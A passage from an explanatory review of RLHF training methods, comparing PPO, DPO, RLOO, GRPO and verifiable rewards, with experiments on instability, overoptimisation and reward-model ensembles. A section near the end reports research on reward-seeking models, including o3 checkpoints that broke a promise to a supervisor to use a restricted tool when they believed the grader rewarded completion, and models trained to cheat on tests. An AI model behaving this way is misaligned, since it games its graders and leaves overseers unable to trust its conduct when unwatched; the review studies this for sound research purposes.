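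| Method, with up to 8,000 tokens of context | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a value network trained in advance | 29.4% |
| PPO with both changes | 41.9% |

Yuan and colleagues' headline figure of 49% comes from runs with twice as much context, so the fair comparison is between 5.6% and 41.9%. The 29.4% run is hard to interpret because three of its four benchmark scores are identical to those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the value network. If the two are the same run, the gain from 29.4% to 41.9% came from less noisy policy updates, and we can learn little from it about the fading reward.

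Copying the value network from the reward model seems less likely to destabilize training when responses are short. Huang and colleagues did this successfully on summaries of at most 53 tokens, short enough for some of the final reward to reach the first token. Zheng and colleagues got similar results whether they copied the value network from the reward model or the supervised model, although training it in advance made the start of PPO smoother. Chatbot answers often run to several hundred tokens, and none of these experiments shows at what length the copied network makes training unstable.

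Developers can detect a poor value network during training by tracking its explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{actual reward}-\text{prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{actual reward})}.$$

A value network's explained variance is 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it always makes the same guess, and negative if it does worse than that. The value network that Li and colleagues trained started at −32 and reached about 0.55 after 800 steps. Across nine saved versions of the network, explained variance had a correlation of 0.91 with the network's ability to tell correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

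### Several updates from one batch

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so PPO normally makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and each further update makes it more out of date. Li and colleagues went through their own training logs to see how often such runs failed. They kept the 74 mathematics runs that had lasted at least 60 steps and measured the policy's entropy, which is high when its next token is hard to predict. They counted a run as a failure if entropy fell below 0.35 times or rose above 1.8 times its starting value.

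| Updates per batch | Responses per batch | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one | 256 to 1,024 | 29 | 23 |
| One | Fewer than 1,024 | 20 | 8 |
| One | 1,024 | 25 | 0 |

The difference is large, but this was not a controlled experiment, because the runs also differed in their starting models, maximum response lengths, clipping limits and rewards. Some used a checkable reward, while others used the score of a trained value network. Runs with several updates failed from three different starting models, and all eight that used the standard clipping limit of 0.2 failed, so neither the starting model nor the clipping limit explains the whole pattern. All seven single-update runs with a checkable reward were stable. But most of the successful large-batch runs came later, after Li and colleagues had improved other parts of the method.

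A run could be stable by this definition and still produce a worse model. In one experiment, the policy's reward was a value network's score, adjusted for length. Its AIME accuracy reached 29.2%, higher than the 25.0% peak of a PPO run with a checkable reward, and then fell below that run's level. The policy had exploited errors in the score, but Li and colleagues counted the run as stable because entropy stayed within the limits.

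*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* reports a better-controlled test of 80 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on mathematics with checkable rewards. Half were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that keeps the clip but replaces the value network with a comparison of rewards across several responses to the same prompt, as RLOO does. GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes over each batch and had collapsed in most configurations by 16. Because GRPO has no value network, a bad one can't explain these failures.

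Splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight parts and making one update from each did not cause collapse. Neither did making four passes over the whole batch, but combining the two could cause collapse. Reusing the same responses therefore seems more dangerous than making several updates from different ones, although the risks add up. Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. used four passes for their summaries, fewer than the number at which GRPO broke down.

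### What PPO's clip fails to limit

The clip is meant to stop repeated updates from adding up to a large change, but it cannot reverse a change that has already gone too far. In the earlier example, a token with an advantage of +1 had reached a probability ratio of 1.5, so the clip reduced its gradient to zero. However, updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push the ratio higher.

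The other 40 models in the clipping-free experiments used an objective that pulls the ratio back:

$$\rho\,\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

For an advantage of +1, the objective's slope at a ratio of $\rho$ is $1-(\rho-1)/\epsilon$. At a ratio of 1.5 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the slope is −1.5, so the update lowers the token's probability until the ratio returns to 1.2. This objective kept training stable for more passes, but at 16 passes the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models broke down as well.

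The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show this with two tokens in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Probability moved | Clip at $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocks further change |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows further change |

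The second change moves 19 times as much probability, but only the first triggers the clip. Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which limits the change in probability instead of the ratio.

To find out which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was already capable of solving, so a stable method should eventually get them all right. Training without any limit on the updates collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Blocking updates that lowered a token's probability further after it had already dropped by at least 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse. These were never more than about 0.5% of all updates. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, training collapsed again.

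This experiment shows that PPO needs some limit, but it doesn't show that the ratio is the wrong one. A probability that drops by 0.5 or more has at least halved, so the ordinary clip would block the same updates. Five larger comparisons on mathematics, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, provide better evidence against the ratio. The existing methods often became unstable, and GRPO collapsed in one setup, while DPPO remained stable. The clip also slowed learning. Most of the tokens it blocked were rare, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster when Qi and colleagues lifted the limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1.

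The benefits of better optimisation are less certain with a learned reward model. DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further than GRPO in two tests. One of the resulting policies won 80.9% of its length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge. But a faster optimiser could also overoptimise the learned reward sooner.

The clipping-free objective raised the learned reward more gradually than the clipped one. In a test on Llama3-8B, only the policy trained with the clip wrote longer and longer responses. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval were similar, at 18.2% with the clip and 17.1% without, but after adjustment for length they were 7.3% and 11.3%. On IFEval, a test of precise instructions, the model's score fell from 59.6 before training to 47.0 with the clip and 55.6 without. These scores compare finished runs rather than policies at the same KL divergence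 from the reference model, so the clipping-free policy may have done better only because it had moved less far from that model.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training systems often use one program to generate responses quickly and another to calculate the updates. Even with identical weights, the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities. If the first program gives a rare token a probability of 0.00001 and the second gives it 0.00002, PPO's probability ratio for that token is already 2 before any update, and PPO handles this numerical error as a change in the policy.

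Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch grew during unstable runs until performance collapsed. Many open-source programs hide the mismatch by recalculating the original probabilities with the training program and measuring later changes from there, so the ratio starts at exactly 1. In the test with 1,460 problems, a clipped method that did this collapsed. DPPO was stable in the same test, but it also collapsed when it was changed to use the recalculated probabilities. Measuring changes from the probabilities that actually generated the text is therefore safer, and it avoids the recalculation, which takes about a quarter of the total computation.

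These experiments used mathematics problems with checkable rewards. The mismatch arises before the response is scored, so it should affect RLHF too, but the experiments don't measure how often it causes an RLHF run to fail.

Rounding can cause a related problem within a single program. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO with learned reward models to train models of 70 to 410 million parameters. When they used bfloat16, a number format that saves memory, the probability ratios in models below 200 million parameters could exceed one million within the first few steps. They attribute this to the rounding of log probabilities, and a more precise format solved the problem.

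Rounding the final log probabilities can't be the whole explanation, however. Near a log probability of −10, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two of them can change their ratio by only about 6%. For the ratio to reach one million, the log probabilities must differ by almost 14. Errors elsewhere in the network, or bad updates they caused, must have contributed.

### Why the same recipe gives different results

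Reproducing a published PPO result can depend on details that are easy to miss. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 in their reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation system. For example, the reward model's score is meaningless for a summary that lacks an end-of-text token, so their program gives every such summary a fixed score of −1, which also trains the policy to finish within the length limit. When a Reddit post is too long, the program removes whole paragraphs from the end so that the text doesn't stop mid-sentence.

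OpenAI's paper and its code seem to disagree about the scale of the random starting weights in the reward model's last layer. In a network 2,048 units wide, reading the paper's figure as a standard deviation would make these weights about 45 times too small. Huang and colleagues justify many of these details by pointing to OpenAI's code or explaining their purpose, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

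Software can also fail without an error message. Haque and colleagues found that some versions of a popular library froze the weights that PPO was supposed to train. The program generated responses and calculated losses as usual, but the policy never changed. Someone who saw only the flat reward might have concluded that PPO doesn't work on small models.

The random seed can also affect whether a run fails. Huang and colleagues ran their whole pipeline with four seeds at each of three model sizes. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5. But two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model and won less than 20% of the time. These two runs produced summaries with no spaces between words. Both had earned a higher total reward than the others, even after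 the KL penalty, so PPO had succeeded in increasing its objective and the failure was overoptimisation.

This could not have been predicted from held-out accuracy, which averaged 62.8% across the four reward models at that size, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Changing the seed also changed the supervised model and the reward model, so it is unclear from these results whether PPO would have varied as much with a single fixed reward model.

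Li and colleagues repeated one experiment three times with the same recorded seed settings. The runs' best AIME scores were 24.6%, 26.2% and 26.2%, and their final scores were 20.0%, 23.8% and 20.0%. Much of this spread comes from the test, which has only 30 problems. Each run's average over its last ten evaluations was between 21.8% and 22.6%. Someone who compared two methods by the final score of one run each could easily mistake noise for a real improvement.

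There is little evidence about how often PPO fails, because few teams repeat their runs. If four runs out of four succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. Even the 25 successes out of 25 in Li's logs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Haque and colleagues report confidence intervals for 15 combinations of model and dataset, but these reflect differences between prompts within a single run, so they don't measure how much results would vary if someone trained the model again.

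### Telling optimiser failure from reward exploitation

A single curve rarely identifies the cause of a failure. In Wang and colleagues' PPO runs, the KL divergence became steadier after they corrected the annotations, with no change to PPO. Shrinking responses can also have different causes. In Yuan's experiments the cause was a bad value network, but in one of Li's the reward favoured short responses, and response length fell by 73% within 100 steps.

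The most informative test is to replace the learned reward with one that can be verified directly, keeping everything else the same. If training still collapses, the optimiser is the cause. If it doesn't, the reward model is the most likely cause, although the new task may also be easier to optimise. The table lists other signs, which are most useful in combination.

| What to look at | Suggests optimiser failure | Suggests exploitation of the reward model |
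|---|---|---|
| Reward and human judgement | Both fall | Reward rises while human judgement stalls or falls |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Jumps suddenly, with no lasting gain in reward | Climbs along with the reward |
| Response length | Changes sharply although the reward doesn't depend on length | Moves in the direction that the reward model favours |
| Entropy and gradients | Entropy crashes or soars, often with large gradients | Text becomes repetitive while gradients stay normal |
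| Explained variance of the value network | Negative, or falling sharply | Healthy |
| Probability ratios before the first update | Far from 1 for many tokens | Close to 1 |
| Policy weights | Don't change at all, which points to a software fault | Change normally |
| Fewer passes over each batch | Training becomes stable | Quality still falls once the reward gets high enough |
| Best-of-n with the same reward model | Quality keeps improving as $n$ grows | Quality falls at large $n$ |

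## What happens when PPO or the separate reward model is removed

The main alternatives to PPO-based RLHF remove different parts of it, so comparing them can show which part causes a fault. If quality still falls in training without PPO, PPO can't be the only cause of the fall. Similarly, a learned reward model can't be the only cause of collapse if runs still collapse when a program checks the answers.

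| Method | Source of the reward | Value network | Clip | Trains on fresh responses from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model or automatic check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | Reward model or automatic check | No | No | Yes |
| GRPO | Reward model or automatic check | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | The policy's own probabilities | No | No | No |
| Iterative DPO | Usually a reward model, which labels new pairs | No | No | Between rounds |

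### DPO still fits a reward

DPO removes the most. In its loss, derived earlier, an implicit reward takes the place of the reward model's score:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The substitution does not restrict which Bradley-Terry preferences can be represented. Subtracting $\beta\log Z$ from all of a reward model's scores for a prompt, where $Z$ is the constant in the exact solution, shifts them equally, so its predictions and optimal policy stay the same. The shifted scores equal $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ exactly. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent policy. DPO therefore fits a reward to the same comparisons with the same loss as a separate reward model, but represents it through the policy's probabilities.

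The consequences of that loss also carry over to DPO. In the earlier example, where annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, DPO's loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's. At $\beta = 0.05$, the policy then favours A by 485 million to one, the same ratio as under PPO's objective.

If only one annotator has judged a pair, as in most datasets, DPO's loss for that pair keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. DPO therefore keeps lowering that probability until training ends or contrary evidence from similar pairs counteracts the effect.

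### Overoptimisation without PPO

If PPO caused overoptimisation, DPO should not show it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

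They also tested two relatives of DPO. SLiC stops increasing the difference between the implicit rewards in a pair once it reaches 1. IPO's squared loss is lowest at a difference of 1, so it also reduces larger differences.

With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as policies moved further from the reference model. When the KL constraint was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. They had not yet been trained on any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO overoptimised least, with little or no overoptimisation at 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC did no better than DPO, perhaps because updates for other pairs can push a pair's difference past 1 and SLiC does not bring it back.

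The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO, $d(a - b\log d)$, fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't establish a particular formula for it. Penalising length did not prevent the decline. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's held-out accuracy had no visible relationship with the win rate, so developers could not have used it to predict the decline.

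The cause may differ from the one in PPO. A PPO run keeps scoring new responses with the reward model, which overrates some of them. DPO never samples new responses, but its loss lets the probability of responses outside the compared pairs drift, as in the earlier example with an unjudged third response. Probabilities can also drift for responses that the reference model often writes. Suppose it writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and other responses 20%, and annotators prefer A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.63 both for a policy that writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and for one that writes A 20% of the time, B 5% and other responses 75%.

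Rafailov and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a toy problem with a single comparison, where all three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. But a falling probability for the preferred response is not always a bad sign. In the summary experiments, the win rate at first rose as the preferred summaries became less likely, and only later fell. Some decrease is unavoidable if the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred responses, because any change to the policy lowers the average log probability of the reference model's own samples.

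GPT-4 judged all these summaries, so the peak might be elsewhere for human readers. But the rise and fall occurred without any reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that fixing or replacing PPO would not end overoptimisation.

### How well the implicit reward generalises

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, since its implicit rewards rank any two responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these rankings with those of separate reward models trained on the same preference pairs. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one of three preference datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

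On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in only 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse in more controlled tests that changed only the prompts or only the responses. One conjecture is that DPO ties the reward to the model's ability to write a good response, which is harder than recognising one.

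Lin and colleagues then checked whether this difference affects the trained policy. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. After ordinary DPO, a 2-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% when a separate reward model chose the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. A language model again judged the comparisons, and Lin and colleagues tested only one policy. Still, the results suggest that removing the separate reward model makes unfamiliar responses harder to judge, which was already the main worry about reward models.

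### DPO against PPO

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later comparisons mostly favour PPO, but the margin depends heavily on the task and data.

Xu and colleagues found some of the largest gaps between PPO and DPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on comparisons that ranked safety above helpfulness. The share of safe responses rose from 41.6% to 55.4% with DPO and to 99.5% with PPO. Much of DPO's shortfall came from the data. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the share to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs with two safe ones raised it to 95.8% but made the model less helpful.

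Iterative DPO scored 99.9% on safety, slightly above PPO. It restored two things that DPO had removed, fresh responses and a learned reward model to label them, but did not use PPO. PPO's safety advantage over DPO therefore seems to have come largely from the data it trained on. PPO's answers were still clearly more helpful. Learned models produced both the safety and the helpfulness scores.

On Anthropic's chat comparisons, the difference was smaller. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better than DPO's in 42% of cases and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO's lead was narrower, with 36% rated better and 28% worse.

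Programming gives a cleaner test of the algorithms because test cases can replace both the learned reward model in training and the AI judge in evaluation. The table gives results for Code Llama 34B, a language model specialised in code. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model could submit 10 programs selected from 1,000.

| Problems | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
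|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, interview | 10.1% | – | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| APPS, competition | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless code fragments. Supervised training on comparisons can therefore break down as badly as a PPO run. Iterative DPO used nearly perfect labels and still made the model worse, so a faulty reward can't explain its failure. However, iterative DPO and PPO used different data. For APPS, iterative DPO learned from five attempts per problem, plus a dataset solution if all five failed, while PPO kept sampling new attempts. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, the PPO model scored slightly below the starting model on all three APPS levels.

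The same experiments show that PPO can easily lose such a comparison if it is poorly implemented. With batches of 64 and no extra techniques, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half as many as the model had solved before training. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference model to 44.4%. On chat, an independent reward model's score rose from 0.532 before PPO to 0.706 with basic PPO, and the same three changes raised it only to 0.718. Poor implementation therefore hurt PPO much more on hard programming problems than on chat.

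In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled the data more tightly. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, with DPO and with PPO on identical comparisons from each of five datasets. They also varied the other ingredients separately. They measured performance by the average score on 11 benchmarks, which was 56.8 before preference training.

| What changed | Average score |
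|---|---|
| Preference data, across all the datasets tried with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
| PPO in place of DPO, on the same data | 0.7 higher on average |
| PPO's reward model, from 13 to 70 billion parameters | From 62.2 to 62.8 |
| More varied comparisons for the 13-billion reward model | From 62.2 to 61.6 |
| More mathematics and code among PPO's prompts | From 62.2 to 61.9 |

The choice of data affected performance far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the overall difference was statistically significant. PPO's advantage was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came from one dataset, the votes from Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four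 datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower than DPO's on average.

The larger reward model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses, raising the gain over the starting model from 5.8 points to 10.3. Training the policy with it using PPO brought very little of that improvement, except in mathematics. PPO was also less dependable than its average score suggests. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the large reward model scored 65.8, but only 58.9 when PPO used the wider mix of prompts, which was below its starting score of 61.3.

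These benchmarks are scored in different ways. Programs can check the answers in mathematics and code, while a language model judges the AlpacaEval tests of instruction following. Ivison and colleagues found that continued PPO training raised AlpacaEval scores while scores on mathematics and on following precise instructions fell. The same run could therefore seem undertrained if judged by AlpacaEval and overoptimised if judged by tasks with checkable answers.

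### Simpler reinforcement learning

If the value network and clipping cause most of PPO's trouble, RLOO should do better with the same reward model, because it uses neither. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this on summarization and on Anthropic's chat data. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with human-written summaries or the preferred replies in the chat data. The table also includes REINFORCE, an even simpler method that samples one response per prompt and subtracts the average of past rewards from that response's reward.

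| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, chat (Pythia 6.9B) | Win rate, chat (Llama 7B) | Average length of Llama's chat replies, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

The Llama column probably exaggerates PPO's weakness. Replies of 16.5 tokens are about a sentence long, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Vanilla policy gradient, another tested method, helps locate the problem. It keeps a value network but removes the clip and sets $\lambda$ to 1, so the network's intermediate predictions cancel. Its win rate on the same task was 52.3%, closing most of the gap to REINFORCE.

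The clip is unlikely to be the cause, because it applied to less than 5% of the loss on average and switching it off did not reduce the reward. Lowering $\lambda$ did steadily reduce the reward, so the most likely cause is bias from a poor value network. Developers could reduce this bias by raising $\lambda$ or by training the value network in advance.

PPO scored only about 3 points lower than REINFORCE on summaries. RLOO did better than both, but it used four responses per prompt, so part of its lead may come from extra sampling. The experiments support the claim that RLHF on a pretrained language model doesn't need all of PPO's components. They don't show that RLOO would beat the best-tuned version of PPO, and no people judged the responses.

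GRPO drops only the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, argues that a value network costs about as much memory and computation as the policy, and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead calculates the advantage of response $i$ from the rewards of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

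Every token in the response receives this advantage. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so that the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

In the earlier example with rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, RLOO's advantages were 0.8, 0, −0.27 and −0.53. GRPO's are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. If the rewards were a hundred times closer together, RLOO's advantages would shrink a hundredfold, while GRPO's would not change because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division counteracts the slow training that Razin and colleagues attribute to small score gaps, but it can also magnify noise, as normalising advantages can in PPO.

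With a learned reward model, 64 responses per question and one update per batch, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. These gains show that GRPO works without a value network, but not that it outperforms PPO on the same task. Removing the value network eliminates one cause of failure, but others remain, and GRPO runs collapsed in several of the experiments on repeated updates and clipping described earlier.

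### Replacing the learned reward with a check

For some tasks, developers can remove the learned reward model and keep reinforcement learning, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form. A program called a verifier compares the final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

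Replacing the learned reward model with a verifier removes the problem of annotator disagreement and the need to assume the Bradley-Terry model. A verifier applies the same standard however far the policy moves from its starting point, whereas a learned reward model may become less accurate. Longer or more confident answers earn no extra reward unless they are also correct.

The optimiser's problems remain, as the collapses in mathematics training showed. With right-or-wrong rewards, the policy also learns nothing from a prompt if the responses in its GRPO group are all wrong or all right, because all the advantages are then zero. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, every response will be wrong in about 92% of groups of 8 and about 53% of groups of 64.

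A check can also be incomplete. A correct final answer may follow from invalid reasoning, and a program may pass its tests without doing what the user needs. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a reward based on the two easiest tests produced programs that fooled human evaluators more often. A program could not check the answers to most chatbot requests, such as those for advice about a difficult conversation.

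Even a perfect check may not give the policy the goals its developers intended. Whenever the check rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to satisfy the check earns the same reward as one that tries to do the task as intended, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model's behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what the model believes its grader rewards, whether that grader is a learned reward model, an automatic check or a monitor.

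Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but doesn't because it expects the grader to notice, is reward-seeking without hacking. It behaves as the developers wanted, but it might cheat if it believed nobody was checking. Meinke, one of the study's authors, thinks reward-seeking is now common in language models.

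The study came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers took several checkpoints from one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preferences rather than the leadership's.

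In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose on average during training. Its behaviour changed relatively little when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and developers, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more responsive to the documents.

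To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to another model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. The study did not compare learned rewards with automatic checks, so it is not evidence that checks produce more reward-seeking. It does suggest a problem that neither a more faithful reward model nor a more stable optimiser would solve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, warns that even with a perfect grader, a model might behave badly where nobody grades it.

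### Methods in recent use

Developers have adopted the alternatives to PPO in real systems. According to Ivison and colleagues, several strong open models had been trained with DPO by 2024, including Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training with GRPO brought the model closer to human preferences and raised its benchmark scores.

*DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, describes GRPO with rewards for accuracy and answer format. It presents these rewards as a substitute for the value network, but the group average replaces the value network, while the accuracy and format checks replace a learned reward model. A developer can make either change without the other, as *DeepSeekMath* did.

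Documents from 2026 show that reinforcement learning is still central at the leading American companies. Højmark and colleagues write in their shorter account that every frontier lab is scaling it up. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Learned and human signals are also still used, as in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used ratings from users. This evidence does not establish how many companies still use PPO with a value network, but it does mean that complaints about reward models and about PPO now often concern different stages of training or different systems.

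### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Most published comparisons change several things at once. PPO usually trains on fresh responses and DPO on old ones, so when PPO wins, the data may explain more of the difference than the algorithm does. An experiment could separate the effects of data and algorithm by training four policies from the same starting model and the same annotated preference data. The first would use DPO on that data alone. The second would use DPO on fresh responses labelled by a separate reward model, and the last two would use RLOO and PPO with that same reward model.

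The gap between the two DPO policies would then measure the benefit of fresh responses and a separate reward model. The gap between the second DPO policy and RLOO would measure what reinforcement learning adds, and the gap between RLOO and PPO would measure the effect of the value network and clipping. Repeating the experiment on programming problems, with test cases instead of the reward model, would show which gaps remain when the reward is reliable.

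Each method should get the same compute budget, including the compute used to sample responses, and the same number of tuning runs. Using the same $\beta$ is not enough to make the policies comparable, because different methods reach different KL divergences with it. Evaluators should therefore compare policies at several matched KL divergences, and people should judge at least some of the responses.

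The researchers would also need to repeat the runs and report the failures. If the average score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, reliably detecting the 0.7-point difference that Ivison and colleagues found would take about 32 runs of each method. A method that wins by 0.7 points on average but collapses in one run out of ten might still be the worse choice for a developer who can do only one run.

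## How much better reward models and fresh annotations help

Overoptimisation occurs with PPO, best-of-n and DPO, so replacing the optimiser is unlikely to end it. The alternative is to improve the reward model or rely less on its doubtful scores. Either change might remove the errors that a policy exploits, or it might only let the policy move further from its starting point before it exploits them. These outcomes look the same in a short training run, because quality is still rising when the run ends.

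### Combining several reward models

If one reward model overrates a response by accident, others may score it correctly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

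$$\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5).$$

In this invented example, three reward models score three responses to one prompt, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Response | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
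| Padded answer | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Suppose the policy can write only the good answer or the off-topic one. Model 1 overrates the off-topic answer so badly that it also gets the higher mean score, but the good answer wins under the other two rules. If the policy can also write the padded answer, that answer wins under every rule, because all three models overrate it by about the same amount and there is no disagreement to penalise.

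Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models' scores share a baseline, which the usual loss doesn't guarantee. If all of model 1's scores for this prompt were 5 lower, its score would always be the lowest, and the off-topic answer would win. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. In some experiments they randomly flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward never fell as the number of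 samples grew under the two cautious rules, but it fell under the mean when labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality. These runs lasted 3,000 steps, so quality might have declined in longer runs. The simulated mistakes were also random, so the reward models had no common bias to learn.

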